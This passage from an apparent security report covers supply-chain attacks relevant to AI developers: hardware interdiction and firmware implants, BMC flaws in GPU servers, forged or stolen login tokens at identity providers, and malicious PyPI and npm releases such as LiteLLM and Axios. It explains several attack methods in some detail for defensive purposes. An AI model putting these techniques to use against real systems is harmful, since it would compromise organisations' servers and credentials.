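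The head of the branch responsible for this work wrote the article and called interdiction one of the hacking unit's most productive methods. The branch head had an obvious interest in praising it, but the Syrian case supports the claim. The Intercept's *Core Secrets* (2014) quotes another NSA document that defines the agency's supply-chain operations as "interdiction activities that focus on modifying equipment in a target's supply chain".

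### Cisco's protest

Photographs published with the article appeared to show NSA staff opening a box from the American network equipment maker Cisco. On 15 May 2014 Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, wrote to President Obama that such allegations were undermining confidence in American technology (Scuiletti, 2014). He later asked for "rules of the road" under which countries would leave the supply chain alone, according to Network Computing's *NSA Reports Prompt Chambers To Ask Obama For Changes* (2014). Cisco's head of legal affairs, Mark Chandler, argued in a blog post quoted by SecurityWeek that companies that obey American export law should be able to count on the government not to interfere with their lawful deliveries.

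Cisco also changed how it shipped some equipment. In March 2015 its security chief, John Stewart, said that it sent equipment for its most sensitive customers to addresses with no connection to them, and that some customers collected theirs from the distributor in person. Using an unconnected address makes it harder for a spy to pick out the right box, but it doesn't help if the spy can read Cisco's order records or has an informant at the customer.

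### What the ANT catalogue offered

In December 2013 Der Spiegel published a catalogue of devices and software that an NSA division called ANT made for the agency's own hackers. R&D World describes some of the contents, including monitor cables that revealed what was on the screen and USB sticks with hidden radio equipment. Other entries covered servers, hard drives and firewalls:

| Code name | Location of the implant | Purpose |
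|---|---|---|
| RAGEMASTER | Monitor cable | Lets an operator with a radar unit nearby reconstruct the screen |
| COTTONMOUTH-I | USB plug | Provides a radio link into a computer, at about $20,000 per plug |
| DEITYBOUNCE | Boot firmware of Dell servers | Runs spying software whenever the operating system starts |
| IRATEMONK | Hard-drive firmware | Runs code before the operating system loads |
| JETPLOW | Firmware of Cisco firewalls | Keeps a software implant and a backdoor in place |
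| FEEDTROUGH | Juniper NetScreen firewalls | Keeps software implants in place through restarts and upgrades |

*IRONCHEF* (Schneier, 2014) reproduces one entry that shows how an implant could combine hardware and firmware. The implant, also called IRONCHEF, altered the boot firmware of certain HP servers and worked with an added radio device. If somebody removed the spying software from the server, the NSA's operators could use the radio link to find out why and reinstall it, even if the server was disconnected from the internet.

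The catalogue's pages date from about 2008 and 2009, and many of the products they target are long obsolete. The pages show what one agency could do then, and its methods have probably improved since. Most entries don't record how often anyone used the implant or against whom.

### Interdiction and factory tampering

In an interdiction, the attackers alter a few devices and know who will receive them, so they don't have to sort through thousands of victims, which the SolarWinds attackers had to do. But they must finish before the delivery is due, and they need people who can open, modify and repack a box without leaving traces.

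An attacker who tampers with a product at the factory can reach far more buyers with one change than by intercepting shipments, but often doesn't know where a particular circuit board will go and leaves physical evidence with every buyer. The attackers behind SUNBURST could switch off backdoors they didn't want, but a chip soldered to a board can't be removed remotely. Added chips are therefore poorly suited to mass infection unless the attacker can direct the altered boards to particular customers. Altered firmware is easier to copy and erase.

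### The dispute over Supermicro

In October 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese military operatives had added chips not much bigger than a grain of rice to boards made for Supermicro, a Californian server company. It said this happened at subcontractors' factories in China and that the chips had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Bloomberg cited 17 anonymous sources. A few days later it reported a separate claim by Yossi Appleboum, a security specialist, that he had found an implant in the network connector of a Supermicro server at an American telecoms company.

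Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the first story in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials. Supermicro then hired an outside firm to examine samples of its boards, including types sold to Apple and Amazon. The firm reported in December that it had found no malicious hardware.

Bloomberg returned to the subject in February 2021 with a longer history and some named sources. It reported that in 2010 the Pentagon had found servers sending information about its networks to China and traced this to code hidden in the chips that start the machines. It also reported that hackers had entered Intel's network in 2014 through a Supermicro update site, and that the FBI had warned some companies about added chips. Supermicro called the article a mishmash of inaccurate allegations.

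Nobody has publicly produced a board with one of the alleged chips on it. A single altered board, if independent laboratories could examine it, might prove tampering, but clean boards cannot rule it out, because an attacker could have altered only those going to certain customers. If investigators did find an altered board, secrecy rules might have prevented them from showing it to anyone.

Such an implant is technically feasible. In December 2018 the security researcher Trammell Hudson demonstrated a small one that altered a Supermicro server's firmware as the server read it. But the evidence against the original story is stronger than the evidence for it. Apple and Amazon made specific denials that could have brought serious legal trouble if they were false, and after eight years no one has produced an altered board. The 2021 claims about firmware and updates are more plausible because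 they need no extra hardware, but most of them also rely on people's accounts of secret investigations.

### A second computer inside the server

Bloomberg said the alleged chips worked through the baseboard management controller (BMC). This is a small computer on a server's main board that lets administrators restart the server, use its screen and keyboard remotely, and replace its firmware. The NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) ranks attacks on firmware among the most significant threats to AI data centres.

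In *Lights Out* (2026), the security researcher HD Moore explains that the controller is so useful to an intruder because it has its own processor, memory, storage and operating system, and keeps running when the server is switched off. Reinstalling the server's operating system or replacing its disks doesn't change the controller's firmware. One older controller, the HPE iLO4, can even read and write part of the server's memory without the operating system detecting it.

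An implant called iLOBleed took advantage of this. Researchers found it on iLO4 controllers in 2021, and Moore dates its presence to about 2020. It could wipe the server's disks on command. When an administrator tried to upgrade the controller's firmware, the implant faked the upgrade and stayed in place. Nobody has firmly established who made it.

An attacker can install something similar without touching the server if the controller has a serious flaw. On 11 March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed such a flaw, CVE-2024-54085, in MegaRAC, controller software that the American firm AMI supplies to many server makers. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025) gives it the maximum severity score of 10. MegaRAC trusted requests that appeared to come from the server it was managing. It determined where a request came from using information in the request itself, which an outsider could falsify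 to get full control without a password.

On 25 June, CISA (2025) added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, without naming the attackers or victims. It was the first BMC flaw on the list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. There is no evidence that anyone planted the flaw, but it gives a state that can reach the controller over a network much the same access as intercepting a shipment would.

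Many controllers are still easy to take over. Moore studied 130,448 remote-management devices on companies' internal networks. About 8 percent could be taken over without a password through known flaws, and including the flaws he found himself raised this to 29 percent. The rate at AI developers may differ, since the sample covers companies in general. Moore used language models to help search controller firmware from 40 vendors, which led to 123 confirmed flaws. A well-funded intelligence service could do the same and keep the flaws secret.

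### What this means for GPU servers

The servers that train AI models have these controllers too. The HPE Cray XD670 was among the machines with the MegaRAC flaw, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical authentication bypass vulnerability in AMI MegaRAC BMC software*. The XD670 holds eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in training.

Nvidia, whose DGX H100 servers rely on baseboard management controllers (BMCs), found 18 flaws in AMI's BMC firmware, which is used across the industry. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's researchers used access to the BMC to take control of the server. They used the remote screen and keyboard to change the startup settings, which gave them control of the operating system without a password. They also rewrote settings in the server's firmware storage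 to switch off Secure Boot, the feature that blocks unsigned startup code. AMI worked with Nvidia on fixes.

Model weights normally pass through the server's main memory on their way to the GPUs, so an attacker who controls the operating system can often copy them. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted and isolated even from the operating system, can prevent this, although accelerators also have security gaps. Confidential computing does not stop an attacker from disabling the server. Eclypsium, which sells firmware security products, warns that an intruder could damage a server with excessive voltage or force it to restart endlessly.

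A stolen controller password or a single compromised controller may also give access to others. GPU clouds can connect thousands of servers through shared management networks, according to InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026). Developers that rent whole servers also face a risk from earlier customers. In 2019, Eclypsium demonstrated that one customer could leave malicious controller firmware on a rented machine that the next customer would use.

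### Trackers in AI chip shipments

In August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers, apparently to catch smugglers. They chose shipments that they thought might illegally go to China. The report, carried by Nation Thailand as *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), cites two people with direct knowledge of the practice. Five others in the server trade said they were aware of trackers in shipments from companies such as Dell and Super Micro.

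The trackers were usually in the packaging, but two people said a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside both the packaging and the servers. Another person had seen pictures of resellers removing trackers, some about the size of a smartphone.

The sources didn't know who had installed the trackers or where along the route they had done it. Dell said it was unaware of any such government programme, and Nvidia said it did not put secret trackers in its products. Nusca (2025), in *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments*, thought it as likely as not that the manufacturers didn't know about the trackers.

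A location tracker cannot read model weights, and nothing in the report suggests that the authorities altered any firmware. But whoever put a tracker inside a server had enough access to install something worse. Other governments could get similar access to servers shipped through their territory.

### What inspection can detect

A buyer can photograph and X-ray a new server's boards and compare them with a board known to be genuine. This is a good way to find an added component, even one that only picks up signals on a wire, but it will not reveal altered firmware, because the storage chip looks the same whatever code it holds. Checking only a sample of servers is weak protection against interdiction. If one server in a delivery of 1,000 has an implant, a buyer who takes apart 50 at random has a 5 percent chance of finding it.

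Malicious circuits inside a chip are harder to detect. *Workshop on Enhancing Security of Devices and Components Across the Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Kuhn and colleagues, 2024) describes hardware trojans that stay inactive until they receive a particular input. If the trigger is a secret 64-bit number, a laboratory that tried a billion random numbers every second for a year would have about a 0.2 percent chance of finding it. Researchers therefore also look for the small amounts of extra power and space that the added circuit uses, but they need a trustworthy design or chip for comparison.

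Hardware attestation can detect changed firmware without opening the server. A protected chip keeps a running value, R. Before each piece of startup code runs, the server computes the code's hash and the chip updates R:

new R = H(old R ‖ H(code))

Changing even one byte of that code changes the final R. The buyer sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with R, using a key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer. The buyer then compares R with the value expected for genuine firmware.

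Comparing the chip's records with their expected values would expose a crude replacement of the boot firmware, but only if those records include the altered component. A server can pass this check while its management controller or a network card runs unmeasured malicious code. A passive listening device also leaves the recorded value unchanged. If the vendor's approved firmware contains a backdoor, the expected value is based on the backdoored firmware, so the two values still match.

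The protected chip and the code around it also have to work correctly. In January 2025 Supermicro patched a flaw that could let an attacker get malicious firmware past the controller's checks, but the security company Binarly found a way around the fix. Ivanov (2025) reports that a related flaw also bypassed the controller's root of trust, the component meant to verify everything else. These flaws show that an attacker could install malicious firmware on some Supermicro servers without adding a chip, but they are not evidence for Bloomberg's story.

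## Identity and single sign-on providers as a way into many organisations

Companies manage logins through an identity provider, a service that confirms to other systems who a user is. An attacker who compromises it can get into the staff's email, source code and cloud accounts all at once, whereas an implant in one server gives control of that server. Some companies run the identity provider on their own servers, and others buy it from a supplier such as Microsoft or Okta that serves thousands of organisations.

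### How one login opens many services

Single sign-on lets an employee log in once and then use many services without another password. It typically works like this:

1. The employee opens a service, such as her company's cloud email, which sends her browser to the identity provider.
2. She gives the provider her password and usually a second factor, such as a code from her phone.
3. The provider creates a token T, a short message containing her name, the service it is for and an expiry time. It signs T with its private key.
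4. Her browser passes the signed token to the email service, which checks the signature with the provider's public key and lets her in.

The email service checks only the signature and never receives the user's password or second factor. Anyone with the private key can therefore create a token in the chief executive's name that the service will accept.

An attacker without the signing key can steal a token the provider has already issued. Most are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. The attacker can also take over an administrator's account at the provider, reset an employee's password and log in as that employee.

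### Forged tokens in the SolarWinds intrusions

The SVR's hackers used SUNBURST to get into their victims' networks, then forged tokens in a common format called SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language). Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Campaign Focuses Attention on 'Golden SAML' Attack Vector* describes the technique. The attacker first gets administrator access to the victim's own identity server, often a Microsoft product called AD FS, and steals its signing key. He can then make tokens on his own computer, without contacting the victim's server again.

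A cloud email service accepts a forged sign-in token without a password or second factor, because it assumes that the identity server has already checked both. MITRE's *Forge Web Credentials* (2020) records that APT29 made such tokens with stolen signing certificates. The victim had to replace the signing key to keep the attackers out, because changing everyone's password would not have stopped them.

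The NSA's *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020) stressed that the attacks did not exploit a flaw in SAML or in the cloud services, which depend on the customer to protect its identity server. Some intruders had enough privileges to create new keys or set up a fake single sign-on system, so they did not need the existing key. A longer NSA notice, quoted in Schneier's *NSA on Authentication Hacks (Related to SolarWinds Breach)*, says attackers had forged SAML tokens since at least 2017 and that many kinds of attacker could do it. The technique alone is therefore weak evidence of who is responsible.

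A genuine login normally leaves a record at both the identity server and the cloud service, while a forged token leaves one only at the cloud service. A defender who compares the two logs may notice the missing record, unless the intruder has used administrator access to alter the identity server's logs.

### Storm-0558: one Microsoft key and almost any mailbox

Each key stolen in the SolarWinds intrusions gave access to one organisation's accounts. In 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used one of Microsoft's own keys, which gave access to accounts at many organisations. The fullest description of the 2023 intrusion is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major security incidents.

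In May and June 2023 the group read email at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the American ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021. It changed such keys by hand, but stopped changing them altogether in 2021 after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. No alarm warned staff that an old key was still valid.

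The key still should not have opened business or government email, for which Microsoft used separate keys. Customers had asked for a single published list of the keys for both systems, and Microsoft provided one without properly updating the software that was supposed to tell the keys apart. As a result, its email service, Exchange Online, accepted business tokens signed with the consumer key. The key and this flaw together gave the attackers access to essentially any Exchange Online mailbox. Microsoft thinks they opened so few in order to limit the risk of detection, as the SolarWinds attackers did.

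The State Department detected the attackers on 15 June through an alert it had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which looked for unusual programs opening mailboxes. The alert had produced false alarms before, and this activity could also have been normal, but the department investigated and contacted Microsoft the next day. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence, which few if any other victims had bought. When Microsoft told the Commerce Department a week later that it had been breached too, the department couldn't examine what the attackers had done earlier, because Microsoft had not kept that log for it.

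Nobody has established how the attackers got the key. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) said the likeliest source was a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. Microsoft realised soon afterwards that it had found no dump containing the key, but it did not correct the post until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

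The same group had been in Microsoft's corporate network in 2021. It got in through the computer of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a company Microsoft had bought the year before. Microsoft gave the engineer a corporate login without noticing that the computer was already compromised. Microsoft suspects that this intrusion led to the key's theft but has no direct evidence.

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the 2023 intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". It based this partly on other cloud companies having protections that Microsoft lacked, but its evidence for those protections came largely from the companies themselves. Its criticism of Microsoft is better supported because Microsoft confirmed many of the failures. Joyce (2024), a member of the panel, said in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he had since seen Microsoft make a significant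 effort to improve its security.

The case for attributing the intrusion to China is strong. The board and Microsoft both reached that conclusion, and the victims included many of the officials who managed relations with Beijing. Google linked the group to the hackers who broke into its systems in 2009 and to the 2011 theft of the secrets used to generate RSA's login codes. If those links are right, the group had been attacking identity systems for well over a decade.

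### Okta's support contractor and support files

Breaches at Okta in 2022 and 2023 both began in customer support. Support staff need enough access to fix other companies' login problems, so their accounts are useful to an attacker even if the identity service itself is secure.

In January 2022 the criminal group Lapsus$, which stole data from Nvidia a month later, took control of a computer at Sitel, a support contractor for Okta. Okta (2022) first warned that up to 366 customers might be affected, because Sitel engineers had opened that many customers' accounts during a five-day period. A forensic investigation found that Lapsus$ had controlled one computer for 25 minutes and looked at two customers' accounts, but had failed to reset any passwords or second factors.

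According to its own timeline (Okta, 2022), Okta cut off the compromised account on the day of the intrusion and received a summary of Sitel's investigation on 17 March. The public learned of the breach five days later, when Lapsus$ posted screenshots.

The second breach lasted from 28 September to 17 October 2023. Bradbury (2023), in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, explains that an Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google account on a work laptop. The password for a support-system account was saved in that Google account, and Okta thinks an attacker most likely stole it from there or from one of the employee's own devices.

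The attacker opened files belonging to 134 Okta customers. Some were HAR files, recordings of browser traffic that customers send to support staff to diagnose problems. A recording made while an administrator is logged in can contain a live session token, which lets its holder continue the session without logging in. The attacker used these tokens to take over sessions at five of the customers. The Hacker News' *Okta Data Breach* (2023) names three of them: 1Password, which makes a password manager, and the security companies BeyondTrust and Cloudflare.

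Okta's customers noticed the breach before Okta did, as 3CX's customers had. 1Password reported suspicious activity on 29 September, but Okta suspected malware or a phishing email at 1Password. Okta's investigators missed the downloads for two weeks because the attacker had opened files from the system's general file list, which created a different log entry from opening them within a support case. They found the entries after BeyondTrust gave them an IP address the attacker had used.

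Okta's first estimate of the damage was also too low. When staff later recreated a report the attacker had downloaded, their copy was much smaller than the original because they had left a filter on. Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident* (2023) explains that the full report contained the names and email addresses of all the system's users, many of them administrators at Okta's customers. Okta did not publicly say who the attacker was.

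### Cloudflare and the credentials it forgot

On 18 October an intruder used a token taken from Okta to enter Cloudflare's systems. Cloudflare says it detected the intrusion more than 24 hours before Okta warned it. Cloudflare then tried to replace every password and token that might have leaked, but missed four out of thousands because it wrongly believed they were unused.

In mid-November an intruder used them to get into Cloudflare's internal wiki, bug database and source code, according to Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*. The intruder searched for information about remote access and how the company managed its global network, and copied 76 code repositories to a server they controlled inside the company. They showed no interest in customer data. An alert exposed the intruder on 23 November, two minutes after they added an account to an administrator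 group.

Cloudflare believes the intruder worked for a state, which it did not name, and wanted lasting access to Cloudflare's global network. It reached this view with colleagues in industry and government. The intruder's searches are consistent with it, but Cloudflare published little of the evidence. Cloudflare also assumes that the same attacker had broken into Okta, but its account does not prove this. If the intruder did work for a state, that state benefited from the breach at Okta, whoever carried it out, and nobody had publicly blamed that breach on a state.

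Responding to the intrusion took a lot of work, even though the intruder did not reach Cloudflare's global network. The company replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems and kept much of its technical staff on the work until 5 January. It also returned equipment from an unopened data centre in Brazil to the manufacturers, who found no sign of compromise.

### Salesloft Drift: access through a sales chatbot

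In August 2025, attackers stole data from many companies through Drift, an AI chat agent made by the sales-software company Salesloft. Customers had connected Drift to services such as Salesforce, where companies keep customer records and support cases. These connections use OAuth tokens, which let one program read data in another. Once an administrator approves the connection, the program needs no password or second factor.

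The attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June, according to The Hacker News (2025), a security news site. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took its customers' OAuth tokens. CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that between 8 and 18 August the attackers exported large amounts of Salesforce data, then searched it for passwords and for keys to cloud services such as Amazon Web Services. Customers often paste these into support requests, so a token for reading sales records could give an attacker access to a company's servers. The attackers also read email in a very small number of Google accounts connected to Drift. The Hacker News (2025) reported in August that Google knew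 of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. By early September, 22 organisations had confirmed that they were.

Larsen and colleagues call the attackers UNC6395 and do not link them to a country or criminal gang. The theft seems to have been opportunistic, but an intelligence service could use the same tokens more quietly, since it would need to read only a few customers' data. None of the break-ins at Okta or Salesloft is known to have required skills that only a state has. An AI developer might guard its research servers closely and still leave a key to them in a support ticket that a sales chatbot could read.

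### What the defences cost

A hardware module can protect a token-signing key from being copied, as it does for code-signing keys. An intruder on the identity server could then forge tokens only while they still had access. The board recommends isolated key storage but accepts that hardware modules may not be practical for the largest services.

Automatic key replacement limits the damage from a theft. If a provider changes its key every month and rejects the old one immediately, a key stolen at a random moment works for about two more weeks on average. Microsoft's key still worked after seven years. Changing keys can also cause outages, like the one that led Microsoft to stop doing it, because a mistake can lock out millions of legitimate users.

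A provider can also record every token it issues and reject any that aren't in the record, which would catch a forgery made elsewhere. Google told the board that it does this as much as possible. The check doesn't work when outside services rely on a cloud company's identity provider, which is how many companies use single sign-on.

Tying tokens to devices protects against token theft. The employee's device holds its own private key, and the provider puts a hash of the matching public key in the token. The service then requires the device to sign each request with the private key, so someone who copied the token from a support file could not use it. This would not have stopped Storm-0558, because someone with the provider's signing key could issue a token tied to their own device. Every service and program also has to support the method, and older ones often don't.

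After its 2023 breach, Okta began requiring administrators to log in again if their session moves to a different network operator, and by default it ends their sessions after 12 hours or 15 idle minutes. The network check inconveniences administrators who travel, and an attacker using the same operator could still pass it. Okta later added options to end a session whenever the IP address changes and to grant administrator rights only while someone needs them.

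Cloudflare credits hardware security keys, small devices that staff use as a second factor, with helping to limit the intruder's movements. But the intruder used credentials that belonged to programs, which cannot use a physical key. A company needs to keep a complete list of such credentials, give them short expiry times, and accept that an expired one will occasionally break something.

An AI developer could protect its most sensitive systems with a separate identity provider that has its own keys, administrators and staff accounts. The servers that store model weights would then reject any token from the provider used for email and chat, even one with a valid signature. Staff would need a second login, ideally on a separate computer, and administrators would have to remove departing employees from both systems. Running the second system in-house also avoids sharing a signing key with thousands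 of other customers, but the SolarWinds victims ran their own identity servers and still had their keys stolen. The extra work is probably justified for the few people who can reach the weights, provided that no administrator of the everyday system can reset their accounts on the separate one.

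## Attacks on the software that AI developers install

An engineer who has logged in properly can still install a malicious package, which then runs with all of her access. AI developers install many packages. They work mostly in Python and download much of the code they need from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a free public site where anyone can publish. JavaScript programmers use a similar site called npm.

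Installing one package also installs its dependencies, their dependencies and so on. The installer normally takes the newest compatible version of each package unless a programmer has pinned it to an exact version. A malicious release can therefore reach thousands of machines within minutes.

AI tools also change quickly. LiteLLM, a free program that translates requests for over 100 language models into a single format, went from version 1.82 in March 2026 to 1.107 in October, a new series about every eight days. Few users could review the changes at that rate.

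The machines that run this code often hold keys for cloud accounts, source code and paid AI models, usually in files or settings that any program the engineer starts can read. Build systems hold similar keys. They also download packages automatically, as ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever* points out, so nobody reviews each one first.

### Model files that can run code

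Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving data, and PyTorch, the most widely used software for training models, has long used it for model weights. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and some of these instructions make the loader call a named Python function. In an ordinary model file, that function rebuilds a table of numbers. An attacker can instead name the function that runs operating-system commands, and so run a command of their choice as soon as someone loads the file.

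Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has by default blocked model files from calling functions that aren't on an approved list. A newer format called safetensors avoids the problem because it holds only numbers and a description of their layout. But many old files and loading scripts remain in use, and a user whose model won't load can turn off the restriction.

Scanning model files is less reliable. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Their pickle files broke off partway through, and Hugging Face's scanner did not flag them as unsafe. Python runs the instructions in a pickle file in order, so the malicious code ran before Python reached the damaged part.

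### Four attacks through Python packages

The best-known attacks on AI developers have used packages instead of model files.

| Package and date | How the attackers got in | What the code did | Time online | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, December 2022 | Registered the name of a PyTorch component on PyPI | Sent out login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder | About five days | More than 2,300 downloads |
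| Ultralytics, December 2024 | Exploited the project's build workflow, then used a leftover publishing token | Mined cryptocurrency | About 12 hours for the first version, less for three others | No reliable count |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Stole a publishing token through an infected security scanner | Stole credentials | 40 minutes or at least two hours; accounts differ | Stolen files linked to 2,488 corporate domains |
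| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Used a leaked key that nobody had revoked | Stole credentials and loaded remote-control tools | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI | About 49,000 downloads |

PyTorch's experimental daily builds needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own server. Nobody had registered that name on PyPI, so an outsider uploaded a package there under the same name, and the installer chose it over the real one. The fake package copied users' data, including their login keys. Someone claiming responsibility said it was security research and that they had deleted the data. That explanation is hard to accept, because they could have demonstrated the flaw without copying anyone's keys.

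Ultralytics makes popular image-recognition models. Its build workflow on GitHub inserted the name of a contributor's branch (a separate line of changes) into a command, so an outsider could run a command by putting it in a branch's name and submitting a change from that branch. The attackers used this to add a cryptocurrency miner to the released package without changing the source code in the repository. Two days later they published two more infected versions with a token that Ultralytics had failed to revoke.

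### LiteLLM in March: a security scanner as the way in

TeamPCP, a criminal group that appeared in late 2025, reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a free scanner that developers use to find security flaws. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the group published an infected version of Trivy on 19 March. LiteLLM's build system installed it automatically, and the scanner stole the project's PyPI publishing tokens, which the attackers used to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on 24 March. As with 3CX, one supplier's compromise led to another's, but here it took only five days.

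According to LiteLLM's *Security Update*, the project's main source code contained no malicious code. Users noticed the attack because a bug made the malware keep starting copies of itself until the machine crashed, as Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* (2026) recounts.

*Three's a Crowd* (2026), by the Google-owned cloud security company Wiz, reports that LiteLLM is present in 36 percent of cloud environments. The security company Hudson Rock says the infected versions were online for roughly 40 minutes, while Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* says at least two hours. At LiteLLM's usual rate of three million downloads a day, 40 minutes would mean about 83,000 downloads, and two hours about 250,000.

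In August, Hudson Rock analysed a 153GB archive of the stolen data. It contained 433,909 files, and the company linked 118,829 records from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business, Samsung and Cisco. A build machine can produce a new record each time it runs, so the number of files greatly overstates the number of victims. CloudSEK, another security company, counted about 2,500 exposed organisations and stressed that exposure doesn't prove a break-in. Removing LiteLLM doesn't cancel stolen credentials, so affected organisations need to replace them. Some may not know that they need to, because many files contain working credentials but nothing that identifies their owner.

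### LiteLLM in October: a key that nobody revoked

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March, but an attacker got through it seven months later. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traced the second attack to a mistake in May. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives the dates:

1. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM published a settings file containing the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The company quickly removed the file and noted that it should revoke the keys in it, but never revoked the master key.
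2. On 10 October, the attacker used that key to enter the system. He took a GitHub token that the agents used to propose code changes. It belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no restrictions, so it gave access to every repository.
3. That evening he ran workflows that sent him the tokens of two engineers, then deleted the records of those runs.
4. On 21 October, he changed the release process to take its source code from "Berri-AI", a lookalike of the real "BerriAI" account. He started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

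Until that week, releases had also needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company relaxed the rule so it could release more often, and allowed any two engineers to start and approve a release. The old rule might have stopped the attack. But the attacker had the owner's access and had already overridden other protections, so he might have been able to change this one too.

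LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The signature was valid for the same reason that SolarWinds' was.

The attacker put malicious code in Python's startup files, so it ran whenever Python started, even for a program that never used LiteLLM. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), the code looked for cloud and code-repository logins and the login files of AI coding tools such as Codex, Claude and Cursor.

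Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the compromised package. At LiteLLM's usual rate of about 23 million downloads a week, there would have been some 237,000 in the time the package was online. The count was probably lower because most installations were pinned to an older version.

A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the attack 27 minutes after the release, and PyPI blocked the package 77 minutes later. But within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be used with stolen Amazon cloud keys. Running models on other people's accounts at their expense is known as LLMjacking. Google's incident responders have seen fraudulent charges of over $100,000 in a day, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data,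 billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026).

When Martin wrote on 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Nobody has identified the October attacker. Australian police have charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack.

### Axios in OpenAI's signing workflow

On 31 March 2026, a week after the first LiteLLM attack, hackers took over a maintainer's npm account and published two infected versions of Axios, a JavaScript library that programs use to make web requests. Google attributes the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean group (The Hacker News, *OpenAI revokes macOS app certificate*, 2026). The infected versions downloaded another malicious package, which installed a backdoor on Windows, macOS or Linux. According to CPO Magazine, the infected versions were online for three hours.

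During that time, an automated workflow at OpenAI downloaded and ran one of them. The workflow helped sign OpenAI's Mac apps, including ChatGPT, and had access to the signing certificate. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) attributes this to a configuration mistake. The workflow referred to one of its components by a label that could point to new code, instead of by an exact version. It also had no minimum age for new packages, a setting that makes an installer ignore recent releases, such as those from the past few days.

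OpenAI thinks the malicious code "likely" did not get the certificate, because of when the code ran and when the workflow loaded the certificate. It replaced the certificate anyway and arranged with Apple to block new notarisation (Apple's malware check) of software signed with the old one, so that macOS would stop a fake ChatGPT app by default. The block gave users until 8 May to update before the old certificate stopped working. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data, its systems or its intellectual property, or had altered its software.

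### TanStack, OpenAI again and Mistral

Three days after that deadline, attackers published 84 infected versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript tools, according to Mint. They planted files in a cache that TanStack's build system reused, which let them obtain the system's publishing token without stealing a maintainer's password. Runtime Verification's *What the TanStack npm compromise tells us about software trust* notes that the infected releases were signed and carried valid provenance, a record of where and how a package was built. The malware then used npm tokens from its victims to infect packages they maintained. The campaign, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, reached more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI, one of which was the official package for using models from the French developer Mistral.

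The malware also ran on two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes unauthorised access to some of the internal source-code repositories that the two employees could use. OpenAI says the attackers took "limited credential material" from these repositories but no other information or code. It found no evidence that the attackers had reached customer data, production systems or intellectual property, or had used the stolen credentials.

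The repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's products, so the company had to replace its certificates again, this time for Windows, iOS and Android as well as macOS. OpenAI does not explain why the certificates were in source-code repositories. After the Axios compromise, it had begun to require a minimum age for packages across the company, but the two devices did not yet have the new settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download.

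Mistral confirmed that the attackers had published infected versions of its packages and affected one developer's device, according to The Hacker News (2026). Mistral said there was no evidence of a breach of its infrastructure. TeamPCP, which claimed responsibility for the attack, offered to sell about 5GB of what it called Mistral's internal source code for $25,000. The code could be real even if Mistral's infrastructure was not breached, since a developer's laptop can easily hold that much.

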